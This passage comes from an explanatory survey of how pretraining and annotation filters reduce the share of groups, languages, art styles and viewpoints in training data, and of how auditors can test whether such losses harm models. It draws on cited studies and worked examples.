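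Image filters cause similar losses for some of these groups. *Who's in and who's out?* applied the standard CLIP filter to 12.8 million image–caption pairs from CommonPool, the dataset for the DataComp benchmark, and kept the top 30 percent. Captions that mentioned lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender people passed much less often than captions with other identity words, although nobody trained CLIP to detect offensive text. Captions that mentioned women passed 61 percent of the time, about twice the overall rate.

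The results for faces are different. Commercial face-recognition software found 42.1 percent more images of men than of women before filtering and 63.9 percent more afterwards, so women's share of the images fell from about 41 percent to 38 percent. *Who's in and who's out?* calls this *exclusion amplification*, meaning that a group with fewer images in the pool also loses a larger proportion of them. Girls and women under 20 passed the filter more often than boys and men of that age, but older women passed less often than older men.

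Race did not follow the same pattern. Faces grouped as Black passed most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian faces. Black and Latino faces passed more often than White faces despite being much rarer in the pool, which was about two-thirds White. But the researchers formed these groups with CLIP embeddings, so the labels may share the filter's errors.

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor disproportionately gives high scores to images whose captions mention women. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* compared captions in the full LAION-Aesthetics Dataset, where every image scores at least 4.5, with those of images scoring 6.5 or more. Among the identity words audited, words for women had the largest increase in share, appearing in 15,706 captions in the higher-scoring group. The share of captions mentioning Hindus, Buddhists and Christians also rose, while the share mentioning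 men, Jews, Muslims and LGBTQ+ people fell. Captions mentioning Asian and African people did better than those mentioning Europeans, perhaps because captions seldom mention that someone is white.

Keeping more images of women doesn't necessarily improve how a dataset represents them. The audit links the filter's preference for these images to a long tradition in Western art of painting women to please male viewers, but it didn't count how the images portray women, so the link remains an interpretation. So few captions mentioning LGBTQ+ people remain that a generator would have little to learn from. Above a score of 6.5, 102 captions contain "gay", 20 contain "lesbian", 9 contain "transgender" and 2 contain "bisexual".

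### Languages, websites and art styles in image data

English captions made up 35.5 percent of a sample from CommonPool, and 48 percent of them passed the CLIP filter. The filter kept 30 percent of the whole sample, so about 20 percent of the captions in other languages must have passed, and the English share must have risen to about 57 percent. Spanish, Dutch and French captions passed more often than those in most other languages. Rarer languages tended to pass less often, another case of exclusion amplification. CLIP learned from English captions, so this is the clearest example of a loss that comes from the scorer's training data.

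Websites with non-Western country-code domains also passed less often. Among English captions alone, the gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller and didn't always appear, so language accounts for part of the gap.

Stock photo sites had the highest pass rate of any type of website, 20 percentage points above the next highest. Their captions probably describe the pictures closely, because buyers find them by searching. The filter did little to remove explicit material, and kept 1,038 of 4,104 pairs (25 percent) from websites that a separate service had classed as unsafe for work.

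The aesthetics predictor concentrates the data on fewer websites. The 25 most common domains supply about 36 percent of images scoring 4.5 or more, and about 52 percent of those scoring 6.5 or more. Only 13 domains are in the top 25 at both thresholds. Many of the 12 that enter at the higher threshold are sites where independent artists and photographers share or sell their work, including DeviantArt, Redbubble and 500px. An audit by domain would therefore show a loss of diversity even if the number of individual artists had grown.

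The predictor's high scores are also spread very unevenly across genres and painters. About 3 percent of the images in WikiArt scored 6.5 or more. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits make up 39 percent of the collection but 73 percent of these high-scoring images. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings and only one of Picasso's 762 works scored that high. A random selection of the same number of images would have included about 145 of the abstract paintings.

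Cityscapes seem to score best, but this may be largely due to two very similar painters of French street scenes, Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard. The share of images reaching the threshold of 6.5 is 11.7 percent for cityscapes, 4.9 percent for portraits and 3.8 percent for landscapes. Of the two painters' 384 images in the collection, 376 reach it. If all of these are classed as cityscapes, only 3.9 percent of the other cityscapes reach the threshold, about the same as landscapes.

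### Whose ratings trained the aesthetics predictor

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* also traced where the predictor's standard of beauty came from. Christoph Schuhmann, who founded LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, trained the predictor on three sets of rated images.

| Training set | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | 210 | Members of an English-language photography contest site |
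| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The photography site supplied over 99 percent of the ratings but only 60 percent of the images. Because the predictor was trained on one average score per image, a single enthusiast's vote could count for as much as 200 votes by photographers. In the second set, the 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4 percent of the ratings. According to that set's documentation, participants probably live mostly in the United States and Europe, and their taste leans towards fantasy and technology.

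The ratings also measure different things, since contest members judged how well a photograph suited a theme and the enthusiasts judged an image by itself. The AVA paper found that photographs with widely differing votes tended to be unconventional, but averaging the votes discards the disagreement. Schuhmann chose the model's form and its mix of training sets partly by judging the results according to his own taste.

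This history fits the audit's findings, since most of the training images are photographs and the predictor favours realistic pictures. To show that the raters or images caused this preference, someone would have to retrain the predictor with different ones and score the same collections again.

### Losses that recur and losses that depend on the standard

Pages that list products are removed more often than average by the widest range of text filters, including the Gopher rules, several language detectors, two of the four reference-corpus classifiers and all of QuRating's criteria. These filters have little in common, so the cause is probably in the pages themselves, which contain few full sentences. Short pages also score lower on nearly all the trained filters that Lucy and colleagues tested. An auditor who finds that a region or occupation has lost many pages should therefore first check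 how many of those pages are short or list products.

That check would not explain every recurring loss. Topic and length don't fully account for the low scores of Asian pages on language detectors. A sexual-content blocklist, the CLIP filter and the aesthetics predictor all remove mentions of LGBTQ+ people at high rates. The evidence that filters remove African American Language is also broad, but most of it depends on one unreliable detector.

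Other results change with the standard of quality. News does well when the good examples are pages that people link to, and research does well when they come from Wikipedia. Blogs pass rules and language detectors more often than they pass most of the classifiers. Women lose representation under one blocklist, and women's faces do under CLIP, but captions that mention women gain representation under the aesthetics predictor. East Asia loses representation under most text filters but gains slightly when text is judged on expertise, and Japanese prints were among the museum images that scored highest for beauty.

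Rarity alone doesn't predict which groups a filter removes most often. Less common languages passed the CLIP filter less often, but Black and Latino faces passed more often than the much more numerous White faces.

Most of these audits also provide little information about the rarest content. Lucy and colleagues used a clustering method that makes topics similar in size, so each of their 50 topics covers around 2 percent of the pages, and they excluded roles with fewer than 1,000 pages. A filter could remove every page on a rare disease without affecting any of their published rates.

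## Testing whether the loss damages the model

A retention rate measures how much of a category the filter keeps, but not whether a model trained on the remaining data is any worse. The remaining texts may be enough to learn from, or the removed texts may have contained little useful information. Testing for damage requires training models and evaluating them on the category.

### Three training sets

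The basic experiment trains three models of the same kind with the same amount of computation, one on the data the filter retained, one on a random sample of the pool of the same size, and one on the whole pool. Comparing the first two models measures the effect of the filter's choices, and comparing the last two measures the effect of having less data, which any equally strict filter would cause.

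A short training run can't show whether training on a random cut differs from training on the full pool, because a model trained on a hundredth of the pool in random order has in effect trained on a random cut. The two differ only when training is long enough to repeat the retained data, so a developer who plans a long run learns little from a short test.

The auditor should set test texts aside from the pool before the filter runs, since a test set drawn from the retained set would lack the categories the filter removed. The usual measure for a language model is its loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

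Averaging the loss over all test texts hides damage to the rare kinds. If a dialect makes up 0.01 percent of the test text and filtering raises the model's loss on it by 1, the overall loss rises by only 0.0001, even though the model now typically gives the correct token in that dialect a little over a third of its former probability.

Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the class or group where the model does worst. This can mislead if the groups are small. If a test has 100 classes with 100 images each, and the true accuracy on every class is 70 percent, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be 58 or 59 percent. The worst class may also differ from one model to the next. It is safer to choose categories with low retention rates before testing and compare the models on those. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 60 to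 50 percent, the auditor needs nearly 400 test items per category if each model gets its own items, and fewer if both models answer the same ones. The auditor should also train several copies of each model, because two runs on the same data give slightly different results.

### Why a single example can matter

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class in a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, such as different species of bird. He assumes that a model often can't classify a subpopulation before seeing an example of it. A subpopulation that appears once among n training examples may have a true share of around 1/n, in which case memorising the example's label will help with future cases, or it may be a far rarer outlier that will hardly ever come up again. The model can't tell which from one example, so the best strategy is to memorise all such examples.

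The cost of failing to do so is at least

τ × (number of singletons the model gets wrong)

where τ is the average share of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. Feldman's example has 50,000 subpopulations, with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and 50,000 training examples. About 17 percent of the examples are singletons, and τ is 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common classes, a guess is wrong 90 percent of the time, so a model that only guesses on the singletons adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The lowest achievable error in this example is about 15 percent.

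The result covers any learning algorithm, including filtering followed by training. If a filter deletes the singletons and the model can't predict their labels from the remaining data, the same minimum increase in error applies. But that increase is measured against the best use of all the data, and a developer may not have the compute to train on all of it.

An auditor can estimate this damage from counts. The Good–Turing method estimates τ, the average share of a category seen once, as 2·f_2 / (n·f_1). Multiplying by the f_1 singletons gives 2·f_2 / n. If 120 categories appeared once and 40 appeared twice among 10,000 training examples, the estimated damage from losing all the singletons would be about 0.8 percentage points.

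Feldman cites indirect evidence from training methods that protect privacy by preventing a model from memorising individual labels. On photographs of house numbers, a model trained with one such method reached 82.7 percent accuracy, against 92.8 percent for the same model trained without it. These methods also hinder training in other ways, so preventing memorisation may not account for the whole gap.

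The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising can make a model worse if many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory's proofs apply to typical datasets. Feldman's subpopulations also needn't match categories a person would name, so an auditor's list may miss the ones that matter. But the harm might spread beyond the missing category. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare features can help a model handle new combinations of them.

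### The error left when the tail is missing

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, calculate what happens if training data lacks the tail altogether. They were studying text written by AI models, which contains fewer rare items than human text, but the arithmetic is the same for a filter that deletes rare categories. The share of the category with rank i is proportional to i^(−β), and the model answers correctly on any category it has seen at least once. If the data contains only the k most common categories, the error after T training examples is roughly proportional to

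T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))

More training shrinks the term with T but leaves the term with k unchanged, so the error stops falling at some point.

The next table shows this calculation for β = 1.5 and a filter that keeps only the 10,000 most common categories. The deleted categories make up 0.77 percent of the pool.

| Training examples | Error with all categories | Error with the top 10,000 only |
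|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 1 million | 0.94% | 1.0% |
| 100 million | 0.20% | 0.77% |
| 10 billion | 0.04% | 0.77% |

With 10,000 examples, the cut makes no visible difference, because the model would have missed nearly all of the deleted categories anyway. With 100 million, it almost quadruples the error. The cut starts to matter at around k^β examples, which is a million here. A small experiment could therefore make a filter look harmless even though it would do considerable damage in a longer run.

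Real filters usually thin rare categories rather than removing them entirely. In this model, a category with a selection ratio of 0.1 takes ten times as many training examples to appear, so filtering delays learning it but doesn't prevent it, provided some examples survive. Dohmatob and colleagues also show that mixing in even a small share of data with its full tail eventually lets the error fall again. If 1 percent of the 10 billion examples came from the unfiltered pool, the error would be 0.20 percent instead of 0.77 percent.

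The calculation assumes that one example is enough to learn a category and that knowing one category never helps with another. A real model usually needs more examples, but it can also learn about beekeeping from texts on other kinds of farming. The table is therefore a guide to when damage appears, not to its size.

### Class accuracy after pruning

The clearest evidence that an average can hide the loss of whole classes comes from image classification. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) tested data pruning methods, which train a model briefly, score each image by its difficulty for the model or the uncertainty of the model's predictions, and delete the lowest-scoring images. These scores don't reflect anyone's preferences, but the experiments measure the effect of selection on each class separately.

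One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images for which the model's confidence in the right answer varied most during training. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 equally common classes, it arguably had the best average accuracy of the methods tested with one type of network, but its worst-class accuracy was very poor. When it kept only 10 percent of the images, it removed some classes entirely, and it tended to cut most from the classes that were already hardest for a model trained on everything. Failure on a single class has little effect on average accuracy, since getting every image in that class wrong lowers the average by at most 1 percentage point.

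Mild pruning can instead improve a model's performance on its weakest classes. Vysogorets and colleagues cite an experiment by Pote and colleagues (2023) with a method called EL2N, which keeps the images on which the model's early predictions are furthest from the right answer. When EL2N kept 80 to 90 percent of the data, the weakest classes did better than with the full dataset. This is probably because EL2N removes mostly easy images from easy classes, which gives the harder classes a larger share of what remains. A preference filter that scores typical, easily recognised examples highly might well not have this benefit.

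A simple model shows why a smaller dataset can help a weak class. Suppose a classifier sorts items into two classes by a single measurement, which follows a bell curve in each class. The narrow class has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the wide class has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. With equal numbers from both, the cut-off that minimises average error misclassifies 4.8 percent of the narrow class and 12.1 percent of the wide one. Vysogorets and colleagues prove that the two error rates become equal, here at 9.1 percent, if the classes appear in proportion to their standard deviations. The training data should therefore contain half as many items from the narrow class as from the wide one. The average error then rises from about 8.5 to 9.1 percent, but the wide class's error falls by 3 points.

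Their pruning method, DRoP, applies this idea using each class's error rate in place of its standard deviation. If a preliminary model misclassifies 10 percent of one class and 40 percent of another, DRoP keeps four times as large a fraction of the second, choosing the images at random within each class. Training on half of CIFAR-100 selected this way raised worst-class accuracy to 45.4 percent, from 35.8 percent with the full dataset, and lowered average accuracy by less than 6 points. Keeping all the data and giving more weight to mistakes on weak classes during training raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points.

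DRoP also worked on groups within a class. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds are photographed against water and most landbirds against forest, so models tend to learn the background instead of the bird and do badly on the few waterbirds photographed in forests. Pruning with DRoP substantially improved accuracy on the group that models classified least accurately.

These results make retention rates harder to interpret. A filter that keeps every category at the same rate can still leave a hard category with too few examples, while an easy one may lose half of its examples with little effect. But the image sets are much smaller and tidier than a web crawl, and CIFAR-100 has no rare classes.

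### Equal benchmark scores, different coverage

Wettig and colleagues made a similar comparison for language models in the QuRating experiments, training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens chosen from a pool of 260 billion. The next table compares random sampling with selection by educational value, either by ranking or by sampling at a temperature of 2. Perplexity, measured on text held out from the pool, is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The other columns show average scores on groups of benchmarks.

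| Training data | Perplexity | Reading (5 tests) | Common sense (3) | World knowledge (2) | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 8.96 | 50.9 | 55.0 | 14.9 | 44.9 |
| Highest-ranked texts | 10.59 | 54.7 | 54.9 | 14.4 | 46.7 |
| Sampled by score | 8.91 | 53.3 | 56.3 | 15.7 | 46.7 |
| Random sample, 50% more data | 8.46 | 52.9 | 57.0 | 15.9 | 46.8 |

Ranking and sampling have the same average score, 46.7, but ranking has a perplexity of 10.59 and sampling 8.91. Ranking raised the loss by 0.17 compared with a random sample, about three times the reduction from training on 50 percent more data. Ranking also scored slightly below the random sample on world knowledge, while sampling scored above it on all ten tests. With each of the four quality criteria Wettig and colleagues used, ranking scored below the random sample on at least one test.

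The higher perplexity is too large to come from the tail alone. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of 10.4, compared with an average of about 2.2. If that happened on 1 percent of the test text, the overall loss would rise by about 0.08, half the observed increase. Ranking must therefore have made the model worse at predicting a lot of ordinary text. Some of this text may be of no use to anyone, and perplexity doesn't show which kinds of text account for the increase.

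Low perplexity does not guarantee good benchmark scores either. Sampling by writing style gave a perplexity of 8.90, the lowest for any selection of 30 billion tokens, but an average benchmark score of only 45.0. Texts with low quality ratings can also be useful. When Wettig and colleagues selected texts that needed little expertise or contained few facts, the models did better on all three tests of common sense.

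### A filter tested on images from around the world

*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the three-way comparison. The researchers made three training sets of 5 billion pairs each from WebLI-100B, a collection of 100 billion image-text pairs. One was a random sample of the English pairs, one contained the English pairs that matched best according to CLIP, and one contained pairs chosen by a classifier the researchers trained on their own web data. The models all had the same design and trained on 30 billion examples each, so they went through their data six times.

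The table shows average error rates. The "Western-centric" tests are standard ones such as ImageNet, and the last two rows divide the six cultural tests by task.

| Tests | Random sample | CLIP filter | Classifier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western-centric | 23.2% | 22.1% | 23.4% |
| Cultural diversity | 49.5% | 55.0% | 61.8% |
| – Locating a photograph | 65.7% | 74.9% | 81.9% |
| – Recognising objects and landmarks | 33.3% | 35.0% | 41.6% |

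CLIP filtering lowered the error on Western-centric tests by about 1 point but raised it on cultural tests by 5.5 points, mostly because the model got worse at identifying which country or region a photograph came from. The classifier did more harm than CLIP filtering and did not improve the Western-centric average, although it improved recognition of household objects in Dollar Street, a set of photographs from homes around the world.

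CLIP's advantage shrank as training continued, while the damage tended to grow.

| Examples seen | Change in Western-centric error with CLIP filter | Change in cultural error with CLIP filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −3.4 points | +0.8 points |
| 5 billion | −2.1 | +3.3 |
| 10 billion | −1.8 | +4.5 |
| 20 billion | −2.6 | +2.9 |
| 30 billion | −1.1 | +5.5 |

The calculation for a missing tail predicts roughly this pattern. The changes are uneven, as one would expect from single training runs, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

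Filtering raised the error more for the highest-income homes and Europe than for the lowest-income homes and Africa. In Dollar Street, CLIP filtering raised the error on objects from the highest-income homes from 34.3 to 37.8 percent, but from the lowest-income homes only from 67.0 to 67.9. In GeoDE, a set of everyday objects photographed in six world regions, the error rose from 7.9 to 8.4 percent for Africa, the worst group, and from 5.2 to 6.0 percent for Europe. An auditor who looked only at worst-group accuracy would have found a fairly small change and missed the much larger one in locating photographs.

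### How much a random cut costs

Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of less data without any quality filter. They trained one model for one pass over all 100 billion pairs and another for ten passes over a random 10 billion, so both used the same compute. The model with more distinct data correctly identified the origin of 41.7 percent of Dollar Street photographs, compared with 35.9 percent for the other model. The larger dataset made no significant difference across the standard Western-centric tests.

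The results for Telugu, an Indian language, show how this depends on the length of training. About 0.036 percent of the pages are in Telugu, which suggests about 36 million Telugu pairs in the full dataset, 3.6 million in the random sample of 10 billion and 360,000 in a random sample of 1 billion. In the test, the model has to pick the right Telugu caption for an image.

| Examples seen | 1 billion distinct pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
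|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 4.5% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 10 billion | 4.7% | 14.9% | 16.1% |
| 33 billion | 4.2% | 19.4% | 23.8% |
| 100 billion | 3.9% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

After 3 billion examples, a random cut to 10 billion pairs had cost nothing. After 100 billion, it had cost 7 points. With only 1 billion pairs, the model had seen each Telugu pair about a hundred times by the end and still got less than 4 percent right, so repetition was a poor substitute for distinct examples. (Giving rare languages a larger share of the training mix did help.)

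A filter that cuts a dataset to a tenth therefore harms the tail in a long run even if it treats every category equally.

The benefit of more data also depends on the task. When the researchers used these vision models in a larger model that answers questions and writes captions, the size of the original dataset made no consistent difference.

### Removing bad text or removing useful text

Filtered data often produces better models, which may seem odd if filters harm coverage. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web text that classifiers had filtered to different degrees, using several reference sets as examples of good text. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But as filtering became stricter, the loss on most of the reference sets fell at first and then rose, although one would expect stricter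 filtering to make the models better at predicting the reference text. For two of the sets, the strictest filters did worse than no filter.

To see why, the researchers divided one reference set into ten parts by the classifier's score. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the part with the highest scores but rose sharply on the part with the lowest. The classifier gives high scores to text that is common in the reference set and uncommon in the pool, so it gives low scores to reference text that resembles ordinary web pages. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that such a filter works by removing bad text, and doesn't bring the data as a whole closer to the reference set. A model trained on data selected to resemble the reference set predicted that set better but scored lower on ARC-Easy, unless ARC-Easy was the reference set.

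Cleaner data could in principle make learning more efficient, and so help a model even with the kinds of text that the filter removed. When the researchers made part of a dataset worse by shuffling its tokens, models trained on data with less shuffling usually did better even on heavily shuffled text. They found no such pattern for the classifier's scores, so a developer can't assume that a filter's benefits will extend to the categories it cuts.

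Removing bad text becomes less worthwhile when compute is plentiful. Using a sample of 670 million tokens, Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text had an advantage for long-trained models with at least 330 million parameters. A model with 15 million parameters trained on unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking those trained on four of the five filtered versions, even after 100 billion tokens of training. Larger samples required longer training before unfiltered text moved ahead. For a model with a billion parameters, it overtook text filtered by rules after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten through one of 10 billion.

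Adding junk also did little harm to large models. Web documents with their words shuffled made the smallest model worse, but most amounts of them improved a 330-million-parameter model after about 11 billion tokens of training. Shuffled documents still show which words occur together.

Mohri and colleagues predict that the crossover for the full archive will come at 10^30 operations, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 they give for the largest training runs. They cite a forecast that training runs will reach 10^29 operations by 2030. Two methods of extrapolation gave similar answers, but both start from pools of at most 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues also compare the unfiltered archive only with data from the rule-based filter, so the crossover with a strict quality score could come at a different point.

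The two sets of results are compatible. Nait Saada and colleagues used small models and always had enough filtered text to avoid repeating any of it. In that setting, each bad page takes the place of a better one, so removing it does no harm. Mohri and colleagues trained until their models could learn little more from the filtered text, and the discarded text then became useful.

Neither set of experiments measures the tail. The main metric in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* is the average loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic texts. C4 and FineWeb-Edu are themselves filtered, so models trained on the unfiltered pool had lower loss on the kind of text that filters favour. Their advantage on a dialect or a rare subject could be larger and appear at much lower compute, or it could be smaller if the pool contains too few examples to learn from. The average loss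 can't show which, because the test sets contain so little of this text.

### When to expect damage

Filtering is most likely to harm a rare category when the model is large and trains for a long time. A small model may fail to learn the category even without filtering. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a simple linear model that has room for only a limited number of separate tasks. When there are more tasks than it can fit, the best such model leaves out the ones that contribute least to the average error. If the tasks have nothing in common and are equally strong, it leaves out the rarest ones. Keeping the rare data would not help such a model much, but a larger one could use it.

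A filter's strictness affects how many examples of a rare concept survive. Suppose a concept appears in 1,000 of a pool's billion documents. A random cut that keeps 10 percent of the pool leaves about 100 of them, while a filter that keeps the same share but has a selection ratio of 0.1 for that concept leaves ten. If both keep only 1 percent, they leave about ten and one. The filter's selection ratio hasn't changed, but the model may learn the concept from ten examples and not from one. To find out how many examples it needs, an auditor can take a similar but more common concept, delete its documents in stages and retrain the model after each stage.

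Whether filtering is worth this damage depends on how much bad material the pool contains. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combined about 200 public datasets for training models to discuss images, and used other models to score each exchange for relevance, formatting and two visual qualities. More than 85 percent of the exchanges scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for relevance, and 97 percent did for formatting. Training on the full range of data gave better results on later tests than filtering strictly by these scores. When people have already cleaned a collection, a strict filter removes little bad material and mostly discards useful variety.

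Large models tolerate bad text, but false statements are an exception. Mohri and colleagues expect a model that reads often enough that Copenhagen is the capital of France to learn the mistake. They searched Common Crawl for documents on exam questions in four subjects and found that text supporting the right answer was at least ten times as common as text contradicting it. Questions in medical genetics, for example, had an average of 2.8 supporting documents and 0.23 contradicting ones. When a rare subject has so few documents, a single false one could still mislead the model, so removing it might help more than keeping every document.

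A test can reveal damage only if it includes the category and the model trained on the pool can do the task. Māori made up about 0.001 percent of the pages in WebLI-100B. Even the largest model trained on all 100 billion pairs matched images to Māori captions correctly less than 1 percent of the time. A filter could have deleted every Māori caption without visibly changing that score. For a category like this, the auditor needs a larger model or an easier test, such as loss on held-out text.

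## When filtering narrows the range of values

Unlike the tests in the last section, many questions that people ask a language model have no right answer. A filter could leave accuracy unchanged while narrowing the range of opinions in the model's answers. An auditor has to distinguish three possible losses: texts written by a group, viewpoints in the data, and viewpoints that the model can state or act on.

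### Authors, viewpoints and answers

A filter can remove most of a group's texts without removing its viewpoint. If it drops most rural newspapers, the data may still contain the rural case against a wind farm because city columnists made it too. A filter might also remove a religious community's arguments about schooling but keep its recipes and event notices, so a count by author would show hardly any loss.

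A viewpoint can also be present in the data but rarely appear in a model's usual answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examined which values language models expressed when answering everyday requests. It used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (individual autonomy). When a model answered the same request four separate times, on average only 15 percent of the sets included a traditional answer and 30 percent a survival one. When models were asked for four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60 and 53 percent. The models had learned to express these values but seldom did so by default, so someone who looked only at default answers might wrongly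 conclude that the pretraining data lacked them.

Guardrails, the classifiers that block a finished model's harmful inputs and outputs, can cause a similar loss. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guardrails on sentences that at least one pretraining filter had flagged. One of the three, Qwen3Guard, flagged 68.3 percent of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 43.6 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. Even if a developer kept all such text for training, a guardrail could still block the model from producing similar text.

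A model that can state a view may also fail to act on it. For example, it might accurately explain a religious objection to a medical treatment, then ignore that objection when planning care for a patient who holds it. The auditor should therefore test whether the model can explain a view on request, ever offers it unprompted, and follows it when a user asks.

### Measuring viewpoint coverage

Viewpoint coverage is easiest to measure for one question at a time. The auditor lists the positions people take on the question, labels the documents by stance, and sets aside those that take no position, which will usually be the great majority. Ceron and colleagues classed about 5 percent of documents in pretraining corpora as leaning left or right.

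In this invented example, the question is who should have the final say over a dying patient's treatment. The pool has 100,000 documents that take a position, and the filter keeps 10,000. The last column shows how a named population answered in a survey.

| Who should decide | Pool | Retained set | Retention rate | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | 60,000 (60%) | 5,500 (55%) | 9.2% | 48% |
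| The doctors | 36,000 (36%) | 4,450 (44.5%) | 12.4% | 44% |
| The family | 4,000 (4%) | 50 (0.5%) | 1.25% | 8% |

A random cut would have kept about 400 documents in favour of the family, so the filter has removed seven-eighths of what should have remained. But the effective number of viewpoints at order 2 hardly changes:

1 / (0.60² + 0.36² + 0.04²) = 2.04

1 / (0.55² + 0.445² + 0.005²) = 2.00

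The family's view contributes only 0.0016 to the first sum, which is 0.49. The two larger views also became more equal, which raises the index. If they had kept their original proportions, the index would have fallen by 7 percent instead of 2. The order 1 number falls from 2.23 to 2.05, and the order 0 number stays at 3.

To compare the data with the survey, the auditor can add up the absolute differences between each position's share in the two and halve the result. This total variation distance is the smallest share of documents that would have to change position for the data to match the survey. It is 12 percentage points for the pool and 7.5 for the retained set, so the filter has brought the data closer to public opinion overall. But the family's view has fallen from half its share in the survey to a sixteenth of it. The auditor should therefore report both the distance and, for each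 position, the ratio of its share in the data to its share in the survey.

Net scores similarly leave out any view other than the two being compared. Ceron and colleagues subtract the number of documents that oppose a policy from the number that support it, then divide by the total of both. If the policy were the patient's right to decide and the opposing view were the doctors' right to decide, the score would fall from 0.25 to 0.11. That looks like a move towards balance, but the calculation doesn't include the family's view.

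Only the change between the pool and the retained set is evidence about the filter. A gap between the pool and the survey may have another cause, since some people write a great deal about a subject and others never do, whereas a survey counts each person once.

### When annotators disagree

Developers also filter the data they use to train reward models and safety classifiers. Several people judge the same item, and developers combine their judgments into one label and discard the individual judgments.

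Suppose three randomly chosen annotators judge each item, and a minority with share p always disagrees with everybody else. Under majority voting, the minority decides the label only if it supplies at least two of the three annotators, which happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. Some developers instead drop every item on which annotators disagree. The minority then decides a label only if it supplies all three annotators, and its share of the remaining labels is p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³).

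| Minority's share of annotators | Share of labels, majority of three | Share of labels, unanimous items only |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 23% |
| 20% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 0.5% | 0.007% |

Majority voting reduces a view held by 4 percent of annotators about as much as the filter in the example did, and dropping disputed items nearly eliminates it. Adding annotators to each item makes majority voting reduce minority views further. With five annotators per item, a 20 percent minority decides only 6 percent of the labels.

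*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset of posts with three annotators each, and found that models trained on majority labels were overconfident about posts on the disputed boundary between hateful and offensive. But some disagreement is just error, and a two-to-one split may only mean that somebody misread the post. To distinguish error from a difference in values, an auditor needs more annotators and some information about them, to check whether people with similar backgrounds keep dissenting in the same way.

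Choosing a single winner can discard answers that most people accept. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), annotators could approve several answers to the same prompt. On 79 percent of prompts, at least one losing answer also reached the majority threshold.

Reward models average preferences instead of counting votes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of 60 percent of annotators preferring direct answers and 40 percent preferring answers with careful caveats. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives direct answers a reward that is higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41. This score records the split accurately, but if the answers are otherwise equal, a developer who keeps only the highest-scoring one will always pick the direct one. Reinforcement learning can have nearly the same effect. If the model starts out using both styles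 equally, and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the odds of a direct answer become 1.5^(1/β), so 60 percent of answers are direct at β = 1 and 98 percent at β = 0.1.

Averaging numerical ratings can also favour a minority. Suppose 80 percent of people rate answer A at 6 and answer B at 5, while the other 20 percent rate A at 1 and B at 8. B has the higher average, 5.6 to 5.0, although most people prefer A. No rule for combining such ratings is neutral, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues.

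How a developer should treat a dissenting label depends on why the developer asked people for labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who extend the designers' own judgment, annotators who supply evidence about some fact, and annotators who have the authority to decide for themselves. In the first case, a dissenting label is a mistake. In the second, it is a reason to be less confident. In the third, discarding it denies the annotator a say in the decision.

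*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) proposes adding the distinctive safety rules of underrepresented groups to a model of the majority's judgments. These rules can only increase the amount of content the model classes as unsafe, so a data filter that respected every group's objections in this way would remove more text, possibly including text by other minorities.

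### Who rates, and what they can choose from

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talked with 21 language models and rated their answers. The researchers then simulated letting 100 people from the US sample pick one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, the average rating across the population tended to be higher than with a representative 100, which on its own would look like an improvement, but non-white people were worse off.

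No model suited most people. Even the model most popular with US participants had only a 45 percent chance of beating the other models shown with it, usually three. Preferences also varied by region. One model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. These rankings are weak evidence about whole continents, because all the participants spoke English and most regions were represented by only a few countries.

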